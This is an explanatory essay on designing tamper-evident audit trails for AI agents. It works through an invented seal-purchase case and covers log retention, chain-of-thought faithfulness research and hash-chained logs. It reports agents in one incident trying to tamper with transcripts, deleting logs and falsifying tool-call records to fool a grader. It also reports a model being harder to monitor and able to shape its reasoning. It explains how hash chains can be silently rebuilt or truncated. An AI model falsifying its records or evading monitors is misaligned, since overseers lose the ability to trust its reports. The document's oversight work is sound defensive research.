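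The Alaska Airlines flight 1282 accident is a well-documented example of how missing records can hamper an investigation. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of the Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which completed its investigation in 2025, found that the four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that nearby rivets could be repaired, but nobody had created the removal record that Boeing's procedures required.

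In March 2024, the NTSB's chair told the US Senate that investigators still did not know who had done the work. Security footage might have helped, but Boeing kept it for only thirty days and had recorded over it well before the accident. Investigators did establish that the bolts were already missing in the factory, partly from a photograph employees had exchanged showing the plug in place without bolts in the visible positions. They were lucky to have this outside evidence, and it still did not identify who had done the work.

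The cockpit voice recording was lost as well. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody cut its power in time after the landing, so it recorded over the emergency. Since 2018, the NTSB had been asking for 25-hour recorders.

These losses call for different remedies. The removal record was never made, so no retention period could have saved it. Keeping the camera footage for even six months would have saved it, because the fault became visible in less than four. Two hours would have been enough for the voice recording if someone had stopped the recorder promptly. Agent logs need a similar control, a command that someone can give at the first sign of trouble to suspend all deletion of related records. The command can protect only records that still exist when it is given.

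### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI in products already covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

The European Union's *Article 19* requires providers, the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name, to keep the logs they control. The European Commission's *Article 26* page places the same duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif mistakenly attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12.

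None of these duties applies yet. Most high-risk systems were due to comply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

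Six months is short for decisions whose results take years to appear. The requirement of an "appropriate" period could justify a longer one, but Article 19 does not specify how to calculate it. A provider that wants to save money or reduce its exposure has a reason to stop at the minimum. The same amending law gives the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for AI, five years after an infringement to fine the operators it supervises directly. A provider could therefore lawfully delete a log four and a half years before the Office loses its power to act on what the log would have shown. The Office can order operators to retain data, but such an order cannot recover data they have already deleted.

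An agent that buys pump seals would probably not count as high-risk under the AI Act, so the company's interest in claiming its money back is a better guide than the Act to how long it should keep the file.

### Storage and privacy

The cost of storage is a weak argument for short retention. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day fills 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression, if the records contain hashes instead of content. If the recorder also saved 50 kilobytes of text for each action, it would fill about 180 gigabytes a year, or 900 gigabytes over five years. At two US cents per gigabyte per month, roughly what large cloud providers charge for ordinary storage, the full five-year archive would cost about $18 a month.

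A language model usually receives the whole history of the task again at every step, so a recorder that saves each complete input stores the early material hundreds of times. In a task of 200 steps that each add 2 kilobytes, this produces about 40 megabytes instead of 0.4. Saving each new piece once and referring to it afterwards avoids the duplication. Screenshots and video take up far more room than text, so for agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen, storage costs may still force a choice about what to keep.

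Privacy is the harder constraint. The seal file contains few personal details beyond the names of a few sales staff, but the log of an agent that handles refunds or medical appointments is full of them. European data protection law requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need, and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that these rules conflict with detailed logging and list possible ways to ease the conflict, but do not establish which of them preserve enough detail for an audit.

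Keeping only hashes protects privacy fairly well but loses most of the evidence. The same file always gives the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct a long document from its hash. If the supplier later produces its test report, the company can check whether it is the version the agent read. If the supplier refuses or has deleted the report, the hash is useless, and a supplier that forged a report has a strong reason to refuse. Hashing protects short entries poorly, since anyone can recover a hashed customer number by trying all possible numbers. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that even a log without any content reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time, and that shared identifiers can expose who took part in a task.

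A summary is easier to read than the original document, can leave out names, and is useful for finding a case in a large archive. But it cannot replace the original, because whoever writes it has to guess which details will matter. A summary of the test report could easily give the price, the material and the overall result but omit the temperature range, and one of the three explanations for the failed seals depends on that range.

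Keeping sealed copies loses the least information. The company encrypts the complete record, gives the key to someone outside the team that runs the agent, and agrees in advance on the events that justify opening the record, such as a failure rate above a certain level. Most files will never be opened, so few people see the personal data in them. The company can later delete the content by destroying the key, even if copies of the encrypted file survive in backups. But encrypted personal data are still legally personal data, so the company needs a reason to keep them and a date for deleting them. It must also keep the key safe for as long as it needs the record, because the record can't be read without it.

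If a person successfully demands erasure, the company has to remove content even from its audit trail. Sharif proposes replacing the deleted entry with a "tombstone" that preserves the entry's time, its place in the sequence and the reason for the deletion. An auditor can then see that something was deleted and why, but not what it was.

A company could combine these methods by keeping everything for a few weeks, then deleting routine material and sealing the complete records of actions that are expensive or hard to reverse. It would also have to keep a random sample of ordinary decisions, for the same reasons that apply to reviewing successes. Some harmful actions look routine at first, so their full records could be deleted. Keeping hashes and summaries of the deleted material would reduce that loss but not eliminate it.

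### The record for the pump seals

For the purchase of the seals, an adequate record might contain the following. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Arguments and results | Order for 400 seals with part number, price and delivery terms; the supplier's confirmation and order number |
| Data as read | Complete files of the three test reports and offers; the list of pumps with their operating temperatures |
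| Model and prompt version | Exact model name, the company's instructions to the agent, and the settings for random choice |
| Identity and delegation | Maintenance manager, purchasing agent, supplier's ordering service |
| Approvals | None for this order; the purchasing policy in force, which lets the agent buy ordinary parts up to a fixed sum |
| Retries and blocked attempts | First order request timed out; second succeeded; a check with the supplier found only one order |
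| Times | 09:12 reports downloaded; 09:31 supplier chosen; 09:34 order sent |
| State before the change | Type of seal in each pump, remaining stock, and open orders with the previous supplier |
| Alternatives | The two rejected suppliers, with the agent's stated reason for each |
| Expected result | 2% of the seals failing within eighteen months; no figure for the risk of a defective delivery |

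With this file, an auditor can check whether the agent misread the report by comparing the temperature range in it with the one the agent used. The auditor can also send the stored report to the laboratory named on it and ask whether it is genuine. The previous stock and open orders show how quickly the company could return to its old seals.

The file cannot show whether the supplier changed the material after the order, because everything in it dates from before any such change. The record therefore has to continue after the agent has finished. The warehouse should note the batch numbers on delivery and set aside a few unused seals, and the maintenance staff should record which seal went into which pump and when. These notes need the order number, or nobody will be able to connect a leaking pump with a purchase made a year and a half earlier.

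Since the documents contain few personal details, the company has little reason to delete them early. It could keep them until the last of the 400 seals is out of service and the period for claims against the supplier has expired, rather than delete them on a fixed date.

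## What recorded reasons add and how far they can be believed

An agent can take the same actions for different reasons. Suppose the test report for the pump seals covers temperatures up to 120 °C, and some of the company's pumps run at 130 °C. The log shows that the agent downloaded the report, opened the list of pumps and ordered the seals. If the agent noted that the report covers temperatures up to 150 °C, it misread the report. If it noted that the pumps reach 130 °C for only a few minutes a day and that the supplier allows such peaks, it took a reasonable risk and may have had bad luck. If it noted that the seals were unsuitable but nobody would check, the company has a much more serious problem than a misreading.

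OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, also argues that actions alone may not separate an honest mistake from a deliberate one, although highly destructive actions are often incriminating on their own. For example, a model that does badly on a safety test may lack the ability, or it may be holding back. In OpenAI's tests, monitors (AI systems that look for misbehaviour in another model's work) did substantially better when they could read the model's reasoning as well as its actions.

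Recorded reasons can also show which assumption was wrong. If the agent assumed that a supplier's temperature limit applies to continuous use, the company can search its records for other purchases based on the same assumption. It may find valves and gaskets that have not failed yet. A list of actions would not connect these orders, because they have different part numbers, suppliers and dates.

### Three kinds of rationale

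A rationale is the set of reasons recorded for an action. It can be the raw chain of thought, a statement written before acting, or an explanation given afterwards.

The raw chain of thought is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. It often includes doubts and abandoned ideas, which are valuable to an auditor, but a company that rents a model may not be able to get it. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) explains that competitors could train their own models on this text, and that it sometimes contains dangerous information the final answer leaves out. Some developers release a summary instead. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) warns that a summary may drop hedging and self-correction and make the reasoning look more coherent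 than it was. The recorder should therefore note whether it has stored the raw text or a summary.

Before acting, an agent can write a short statement of its reasons for the record. The recorder saves the statement before anyone knows the result, so the agent cannot adapt it to the result. The statement may still be a justification for a choice the model had already made.

An explanation given afterwards is the weakest evidence of the three. A language model does not retain the computation behind a purchase it made eighteen months ago. If someone asks why it chose the supplier, it can only read the file and write a plausible account, and by then its input may also include the fact that the seals failed. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model's explanations of the same decision can vary between runs, and that a tendency to please the user can make them coherent but misleading.

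### How often models disclose what influenced them

A rationale is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Researchers cannot observe that process directly, so they often plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. In the best-known test of this kind, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favours option A, or a data field that contains the answer. If a hint changed a model's answer, a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026). The unfaithful chains of thought also tended to be longer than the faithful ones, so a more detailed rationale is not necessarily more faithful.

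Young ran the same kind of test on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six types of hint. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the share in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. These figures depend on how the cases are classified, since three methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

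A keyword search in the same study found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. Part of the gap may instead arise because final answers are short and nobody had asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a company that stores only the final answers loses most of these disclosures.

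*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint is not the same as reasoning unfaithfully, because a model's computation may not translate neatly into a step-by-step story. This is a fair objection to the label "unfaithful", but the omission still matters to an auditor. If the agent preferred a supplier partly because that supplier's offer came first in the folder, a rationale that mentions only the test report may be accurate in every sentence and still leave out part of the cause.

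Planted hints also test for only one kind of unfaithfulness, in which the model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Davies and Bearman describe two others. A model may need the extra computation that writing allows, even though the words do not reflect it. It may also encode information in its choice of words, which researchers call steganography. To test for these, researchers alter or reword the chain of thought and see whether the model's performance changes.

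### How much a chain of thought still reveals

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) is more optimistic. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, argues that the usual hints are too simple. If a hint states the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down. METR therefore chose mathematics questions that a model had failed ten times out of ten, and added hints of varying difficulty. In 21,272 runs, the hints were so complex that the model had to work through them in writing. METR found only three of these runs in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

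METR counted a run as faithful if either of these was present. In one of its invented examples, the model claims to have dreamed that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream is a false account of where the calculation came from, but a reader can still see how the model got its answer.

METR also had a second model guess, without seeing the clue, whether the first had used one. It detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that did not. With these error rates, if only one run in a hundred in a company's archive had used a clue, about four out of five flagged runs would be false alarms. Such a detector is good for choosing which files to read, but a flag alone should not settle a case. METR's prompts also pushed the models to rely on the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Recognising a copied mathematics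 answer is also probably easier than finding out why an agent preferred one supplier.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested something closer to what an auditor needs, which is whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its answer. A second model then predicts the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once with the explanation and once without. The gain is

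gain = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀)

where *A*₁ is the accuracy of the predictions with the explanation and *A*₀ the accuracy without it. If accuracy rises from 70% to 78%, the explanation has removed 8 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of about 27%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This is a reason to have the worker write its own rationale and not leave a more capable auditor to reconstruct it.

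However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a vehicle should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it swerved. They conclude that most misleading explanations arose because it was difficult to describe how the model used the main facts, not because the model was trying to hide social bias. Their tasks were simple choices between two answers, unlike an agent's work over hundreds of steps.

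### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that monitors are less able to detect what Astra is doing than they were with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

According to the system card, the main reason is that Astra's chains of thought are shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, most of the difference disappeared, but Astra remained worse in two test environments. In those environments, a planted influence shifted Astra's answers while its chain of thought gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". For an auditor, such a rationale is worse than an empty field because it doesn't show that there is another cause to look for.

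Astra can also do far more without writing any reasoning. METR's result was strongest for tasks that a model could not do without written reasoning, so it applies less widely when a model can do more without it. A chain of thought can also explain fewer of that model's decisions.

Astra also has more control over what its chain of thought looks like. OpenAI told models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or alternating between capital and small letters. In chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Raw reasoning was good evidence partly because models were bad at shaping it. If they become good at shaping it, an auditor should treat it more like a prepared statement.

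However, OpenAI says that most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which it was told to, and it found no sign that Astra hides reasoning in unrelated text. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke security restrictions less often than its predecessor. Its actions were also easier to monitor, though in one test both models leaked the same confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

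Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning remained legible. A company setting up an audit trail today should therefore store chains of thought where it can, but not depend on them.

### How a fluent account can mislead

Even a reviewer with plenty of information can accept wrong reasoning. Li and colleagues had models look for security flaws in code, then gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer, and asked it to judge the analyses. On analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human labels in 42% of cases, whereas calling every analysis correct would have matched them in 53%. Of the 34 incorrect analyses produced by three models, the jury labelled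 only 4 as incorrect.

In one analysis, the model claimed that a program reserved too little memory for a text because the function that measures the text stops at a null character inside it. The jury accepted this claim, but two human reviewers rejected it because the functions that copy the text stop at the same character. The explanation may have been persuasive because it used the right technical terms and described a familiar type of flaw.

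Stricter instructions did not solve the problem. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote evidence from the code for each condition of a flaw, it accepted almost none of the analyses as correct. Davies and Bearman also warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even if the model is not trying to deceive it. An auditor should therefore check the facts that a rationale relies on before judging whether its argument is convincing.

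### What makes a rationale checkable

A company can ask the agent for a rationale whose parts an auditor can compare with something other than the agent's own words.

| Part of the rationale | What the auditor can compare it with |
|---|---|
| Alternatives rejected, with a reason for each | The stored offers |
| Assumptions | Later facts, such as the measured temperature of the pumps |
| Evidence relied on, down to the page | The stored copy of the document |
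| Numerical prediction | The result |
| A result that would show the choice was wrong | The result, judged by a standard set in advance |

In *Work Agents* (2026), the software around an agent records each decision with its goal, its constraints and references to the evidence. If an agent recalculates a growth rate for a report, the record shows which figures the agent compared and why it considered them comparable. *Atlas* (2026) recommends a branching display of the directions an agent pursued, rejected or postponed, with links to the resulting files.

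*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) gives a sample record of an equipment fault that shows why it is useful to record reasons separately. The system first gave a faulty sensor a slightly higher score than a faulty linkage. A human reviewer struck out one argument for the sensor because it did not apply to that serial number, and added that replacing the sensor had not solved the problem. The sensor's score fell below zero, and the reviewer approved the linkage as the cause. If the reasons had been written as a single paragraph, the reviewer could still have disagreed with the conclusion, but removing the one wrong argument would have been harder.

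### Lessons from recording design reasons

Engineers tried to record the reasons for their designs long before AI agents existed. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) describes several methods. Issue-based information systems set out each issue, the possible positions and the arguments for and against them. Design space analysis lists questions, options and criteria. Architecture decision records, now the most practical of these formats for software teams, are short documents that give a decision, its context, its status and its consequences.

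Few projects use even the short format. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls the decision record the rarest of the standard documents in research software projects and the most valuable one for work with agents. Decision records are probably rare because the writer has to do the work immediately, while the benefit usually comes later and often goes to someone else.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, describes this problem from experience with a widely used tool that frees disk space. Reviewing a proposed change often meant reconstructing old decisions, because "too much of that reasoning lived only in my head". One of the tool's options could cause programs to run out of memory, and one user took a couple of days to trace a failure to it. Lumbroso now records such decisions and asks contributors for reasons in proportion to the size of the change.

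An agent can write a decision record in seconds, so the time needed to write one is much less of an obstacle than it used to be. But someone still has to read the record, and an agent can fill in every field with plausible text whether or not it considered the alternatives. The company should therefore ask for full rationales only when a decision is costly or hard to reverse, and occasionally check those rationales against the log.

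### Linking claims to evidence with LEDGER

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a system that builds some of these connections without asking the agent to report them. A separate program copies a coding agent's session and turns it into a graph of linked items. The lowest layer contains the original messages, tool calls and results, which ordinary software extracts by fixed rules. A language model then groups them into units of work and larger phases, and adds the links.

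Each link has one of six types. A requirement *frames* a step, a step *uses* a file or *produces* a table, a result *informs* a later decision, a change is *checked by* a test, and a finding *supports* a claim. An auditor can follow the links from the final claim back to the evidence.

In one of two demonstrations, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run, but the graph recorded which test had covered which behaviour and showed that the safeguard was not part of the original design.

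The links are a model's interpretation, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so the interface keeps the original records available. The two demonstrations show that the system can produce useful links, but Kim and colleagues did not measure whether it helps reviewers find more errors or work faster. A link to a test report can show that the agent opened the report before making a claim, but not that the report determined the agent's choice.

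### Two rationales for the pump seals

Suppose the agent had written this before ordering the seals:

> After a careful comparison of all three suppliers, I chose Supplier B because it offers the best balance of quality, price and reliability. Its seals meet our requirements.

The agent could instead have written the following. The details are invented.

- Alternatives rejected: Supplier A is 15% cheaper, but its test report stops at 110 °C. Supplier C covers the same range as B but needs ten weeks to deliver.
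- Assumptions: No pump runs above 130 °C. The report is genuine, though I have not asked the laboratory. The delivered seals will have the same material as the tested ones.
- Evidence: Supplier B's test report, page 4, which gives a limit of 150 °C, and the company's list of pump temperatures.
- Prediction: 2% of the seals will fail within eighteen months, with a one-in-twenty chance that more than 5% will.
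- Signs of a wrong choice: More than 6 failures in the first six months, or more than 16 in eighteen.

After 48 failures, an auditor can learn almost nothing from the first rationale. The seals were clearly unreliable, but the auditor can't tell from the text which temperature limit the agent used or what it left unchecked. The text would be the same whether the agent had misread the report, the supplier had forged it, or the material had changed later.

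With the second rationale, the auditor can check page 4 of the stored report. If the limit there is 120 °C, the agent misread it, and failures concentrated in the hottest pumps would suggest that the misreading caused them. If the limit there is 150 °C, the agent did not misread it. Using the earlier figures, the probability that the report was forged then rises from one sixth to one third, and the probability that the material changed rises from one third to two thirds. The auditor would next test the two remaining assumptions on the list, that the report is genuine and that the material is unchanged.

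The second rationale could also have helped before the eighteen months were over. If the seals had failed at an even rate, about 16 would have failed in the first six months, well above the agent's own limit of 6, and the company could have started its investigation a year earlier.

These checks work even if the rationale is unfaithful. Suppose the agent favoured Supplier B because its offer came first in the folder, and found the other reasons afterwards. The auditor can still check the stated temperature limit against page 4. But this check would not reveal the agent's preference for the first offer, so the company might correct only how the agent reads temperature limits. To find that preference, the auditor would have to give the agent the same documents in several different orders and see whether its choice changes.

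## Who keeps the record and how changes to it are detected

After eighteen months, the file on the pump seals is useful only if it still contains what the recorder saved on the day of the order. By then, an employee who skipped a check may want the file to show that it was done, and an agent may benefit if its log describes more careful work than it did. The company therefore has to decide who can write to the file and how to detect changes.

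### Separating the worker from the recorder

An agent that writes the only log of its work can mislead an auditor without meaning to. If it misreads a temperature limit in a report as 150 °C instead of 120 °C and places an order based on that number, it will also write 150 °C in its log. Only a copy of the report that did not pass through the agent shows the real limit. An agent also can't log an action it doesn't know it took, such as an order that reached the supplier even though the agent received an error message.

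The log can also give an agent a motive to falsify it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. At least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. They wrongly believed that an automated grader would read the transcripts and disqualify the agents for cheating. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive this grader, not people. An audit trail that decides which permissions an agent keeps could plausibly create a similar motive.

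An intruder who takes over the agent's machine also gets access to any log stored on it. *Store on Separate Physical Systems or Components*, a security rule from the US standards agency NIST, therefore calls for keeping audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited. Some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied tried to delete log files in their own workspace, while others correctly recognised that those files were not the real record.

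The recorder can be much less capable than the agent it monitors. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes a system for agents on supercomputers. A small program inside the operating system captures the basic operations that software uses to open files or contact other machines. The whole system, including the part that checks rules and keeps the log, has about 4,300 lines of code, few enough for a person to review.

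Simple software also has an advantage over a language model for keeping the record. If a supplier's offer contains hidden text telling AI systems to leave it out of their notes, a language model might comply, while a program that only copies data would save the hidden text with everything else. However, entries recorded at such a low level are hard to interpret. They may show that the agent sent four kilobytes to a certain address, but not that it ordered seals.

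Having someone other than the agent keep the record is valuable even when the auditor is no more skilled than the agent. If the company has a second instance of the same agent review the seal purchase, that instance knows no more about materials than the first. But it can compare the agent's note with an untouched copy of the report and see that the numbers differ. If the agent had kept the file and could edit it, even a much more skilled auditor might be able to check only whether the agent's account was consistent.

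### Auditors built on the same model

Separate passwords and storage can stop two copies of a model from altering each other's files, just as they can for two unrelated models. But the copies may still make the same mistakes, such as misreading the same table, because they had the same training.

Suppose an agent misreads 30 test reports in 1,000 orders, and the auditor normally overlooks 10% of such mistakes. An auditor whose errors are unrelated to the agent's would miss 3 of the 30. If the auditor always missed half of them because it shared the agent's blind spot, and overlooked 10% of the rest, it would miss 16 or 17. These figures are invented, but they show how much a shared weakness can reduce the benefit of a second check.

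There is little evidence on how much this matters in practice. Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts and found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. They also could not rule out that it had misled them, because some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. But only about 5% of the agents did, and nearly all the others ran on an internal OpenAI model, so the reviewer may have tended to accept whatever account it was reading, whichever model had written it.

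*Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) proposes a group of auditors that combines fixed rules, small statistical classifiers and language models, all simpler than the agent they check, to reduce shared blind spots. The design is sensible, but Gupta's experiments remove the auditors only as a group, so they don't show whether the mixture helps. A company can test its own auditor on old files in which people have already found the agent's mistakes. Real mistakes are better test cases than invented ones because they will reveal any blind spot the auditor and agent share.

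### Recording an action at the tool boundary

The best place for the recorder is the tool boundary, where the agent's request leaves the model and other software executes it. For the seal order, the process could run as follows:

1. The agent writes a request to order 400 seals, with the part number, price and delivery terms. Nothing has happened outside the agent yet.
2. The recorder receives the request and saves its full text with the time, a serial number and the agent's identity.
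3. The recorder forwards the request to the supplier's ordering service, which executes it.
4. The supplier's reply reaches the recorder, which saves it before passing it to the agent.
5. The recorder sends a copy of both entries to a system that neither the agent nor the team running it can change.

Because the recorder saves each request before forwarding it, a crash after forwarding leaves a request without a result in the log, and an auditor knows to ask the supplier whether there is an order. If the recorder saved only completed actions, the same crash could leave the company with an order and no log entry. For the same reason, the recorder should refuse to forward any request it could not save, although this means a full disk can stop all purchasing.

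None of this works if the agent can bypass the recorder. Gupta claims that an agent cannot act undetected because the system rejects any tool call without a signed receipt, but this holds only for tools the system controls. An agent that knows the company's password for the supplier's website could place an order there through an ordinary browser. The recorder should therefore hold the password, and the network should block other routes to the website.

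*Mandato* (2026) proposes a way to look for gaps in the log. Testers would restart the recorder and interrupt the services it depends on, then compare the calls that reached the receiving system with the entries in the log. They would treat any missing entry as a defect. This is a plan, with no published results so far.

Recording adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report that the whole check before a tool call added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of 1,000 calls. At the median, 200 calls would add less than two seconds to a task, while a language model often needs 1 to 30 seconds for a single response.

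Writing the entry usually takes a small part of the total time. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds for each log entry, compared with 358 milliseconds for a language-model check of whether the request was safe. However, its log is a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries eventually overwrite the oldest ones. Permanent storage takes longer, though the delay is still negligible for an agent that buys seals. In *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026), saving an entry in a database took a median of 6.34 milliseconds, though over only 20 measurements.

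### Hash chains

A separate recorder keeps the agent away from the log, but the people who administer the recorder can still edit it. A hash chain makes some of those edits detectable. With each entry, the recorder stores a hash computed from the entry itself and the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *e*ᵢ)

Here *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the entry before it, and *H* is the hash function. Each hash is therefore a fingerprint of the whole log up to that point.

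Suppose entry 1 contains the supplier's test report, entry 2 the agent's choice and entry 3 the order. If someone later replaces the report, entry 1 no longer matches its hash, *h*₁. Updating *h*₁ to match creates a mismatch at *h*₂, and updating *h*₂ creates a mismatch at *h*₃. An auditor finds the change by recomputing the chain from the beginning.

A hash chain alone does not reveal whether entries have been deleted from its end. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) tested a log with a hash chain and a digital signature on each entry. The check detected changes to the agent's identity, the model, the time, the tool and the arguments, and identified the altered entry in every case. But it did not detect when entries were deleted from the end, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. An employee could exploit this by deleting the last hour of the log straight after a mistake.

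Anyone who controls the whole log can change an early entry and recompute every hash after it. At the speed measured in *Governed MCP*, rebuilding a chain of a million entries would take less than a second. The new chain would contain no mismatched hashes, so an auditor who saw only that chain would find nothing wrong.

Signatures don't reveal that a hash chain has been rebuilt if the person who rebuilt it also has the signing key. The four-level scale of Nian and colleagues ranks signatures above hash chains regardless of who holds the key. A company that signs its own log could therefore reach the top level and still be able to rewrite the log.

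### Leaving a hash with an outsider

To make a rebuilt chain detectable, the company has to give a recent hash to someone outside. For example, it could send its accountants the latest hash and the number of entries every evening. If anyone later changes the seal order and rebuilds the chain, the hashes from that entry on will no longer match the ones the accountants hold. The accountants can also detect deletions from the end by checking the number of entries. A hash from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is only 32 bytes, and the accountants can learn practically nothing about the company's purchases from it.

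Entries made since the previous evening's hash are unprotected until the company sends the next one, so it could send one every hour or after every large order. The outsider must also have no reason to help anyone change the record later. Another department of the same company is a weaker choice than an accountant, since both departments may answer to the same director. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, mention a newspaper as a possible place to publish hashes, so the company would not have to trust any single recipient.

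If the hashes don't match, the company can recover the original entries only from the full copy that the recorder sent elsewhere.

Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to protect a log on a machine that an intruder may later capture. The intruder cannot read entries made before the capture, or change them without detection. Such methods usually have the machine replace its secret key after every entry with a value computed from the old key, then erase the old key. The intruder finds only the current key and cannot compute earlier keys from it. No such method protects entries made after the capture, because the intruder then has everything needed to produce valid ones.

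### Tree-structured logs

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow, because the auditor needs every later entry up to a hash that an outsider holds. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree instead. In a log with eight entries, the recorder hashes each entry, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs, going from eight to four to two to one. The outsider holds this last hash, called the root.

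To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the company supplies the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 3, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8. The auditor hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the final value with the root. Doubling the log adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log of 2²⁰ entries (about a million) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. For a log of 80 million entries, Crosby and Wallach's prototype produced a complete proof of about 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

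The small proof also helps with confidentiality. In a dispute over the seals, the company could prove to the supplier that the order was in its log without revealing its other purchases.

A second kind of proof shows that today's log still contains yesterday's log unchanged. In *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, Laurie, Messeri and Stradling describe both proofs for public logs of the certificates that browsers use to identify websites. For a log of about a million entries, the second proof needs at most 21 hashes. They also warn that a dishonest log operator can show different versions of the log to different people. The company could give its accountants the root of one version and the supplier the root of another, and each version would pass every check on its own. To detect this, the recipients have to compare their roots, or the company has to publish a single root that everyone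 can see.

Crosby and Wallach stress that somebody has to carry out these checks, because tampering goes unnoticed in a log that nobody examines, whatever its structure. Auditors can save work by checking at random, since a company that tampers regularly would probably be caught before long. The paper also shows how to delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that no others have disappeared. For example, a company could mark records of its large purchases when it saves them, delete unmarked entries after two years, and prove that every marked one is still there.

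### Intact records that are false

A hash protects an entry only after the recorder computes it. If a supplier forged its test report before the order, the log will preserve the forgery. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that whoever supplies the entries can put garbage into their log.

In their investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool-call records in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts. In these records, the command or result shown was not the real one. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests by agents trying out the technique. They searched for subtler or more extensive falsification and found none, but could not rule it out, since successful falsification would be hard to see. A hash chain would not have detected these false records, because the information was already false when it was recorded.

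The agents had to prepare the falsification, and an auditor could still have seen their preparations in these transcripts. An auditor who finds such preparations should treat that agent's later entries as unconfirmed until another source supports them. The earlier entries remain more credible, because this technique could not change them.

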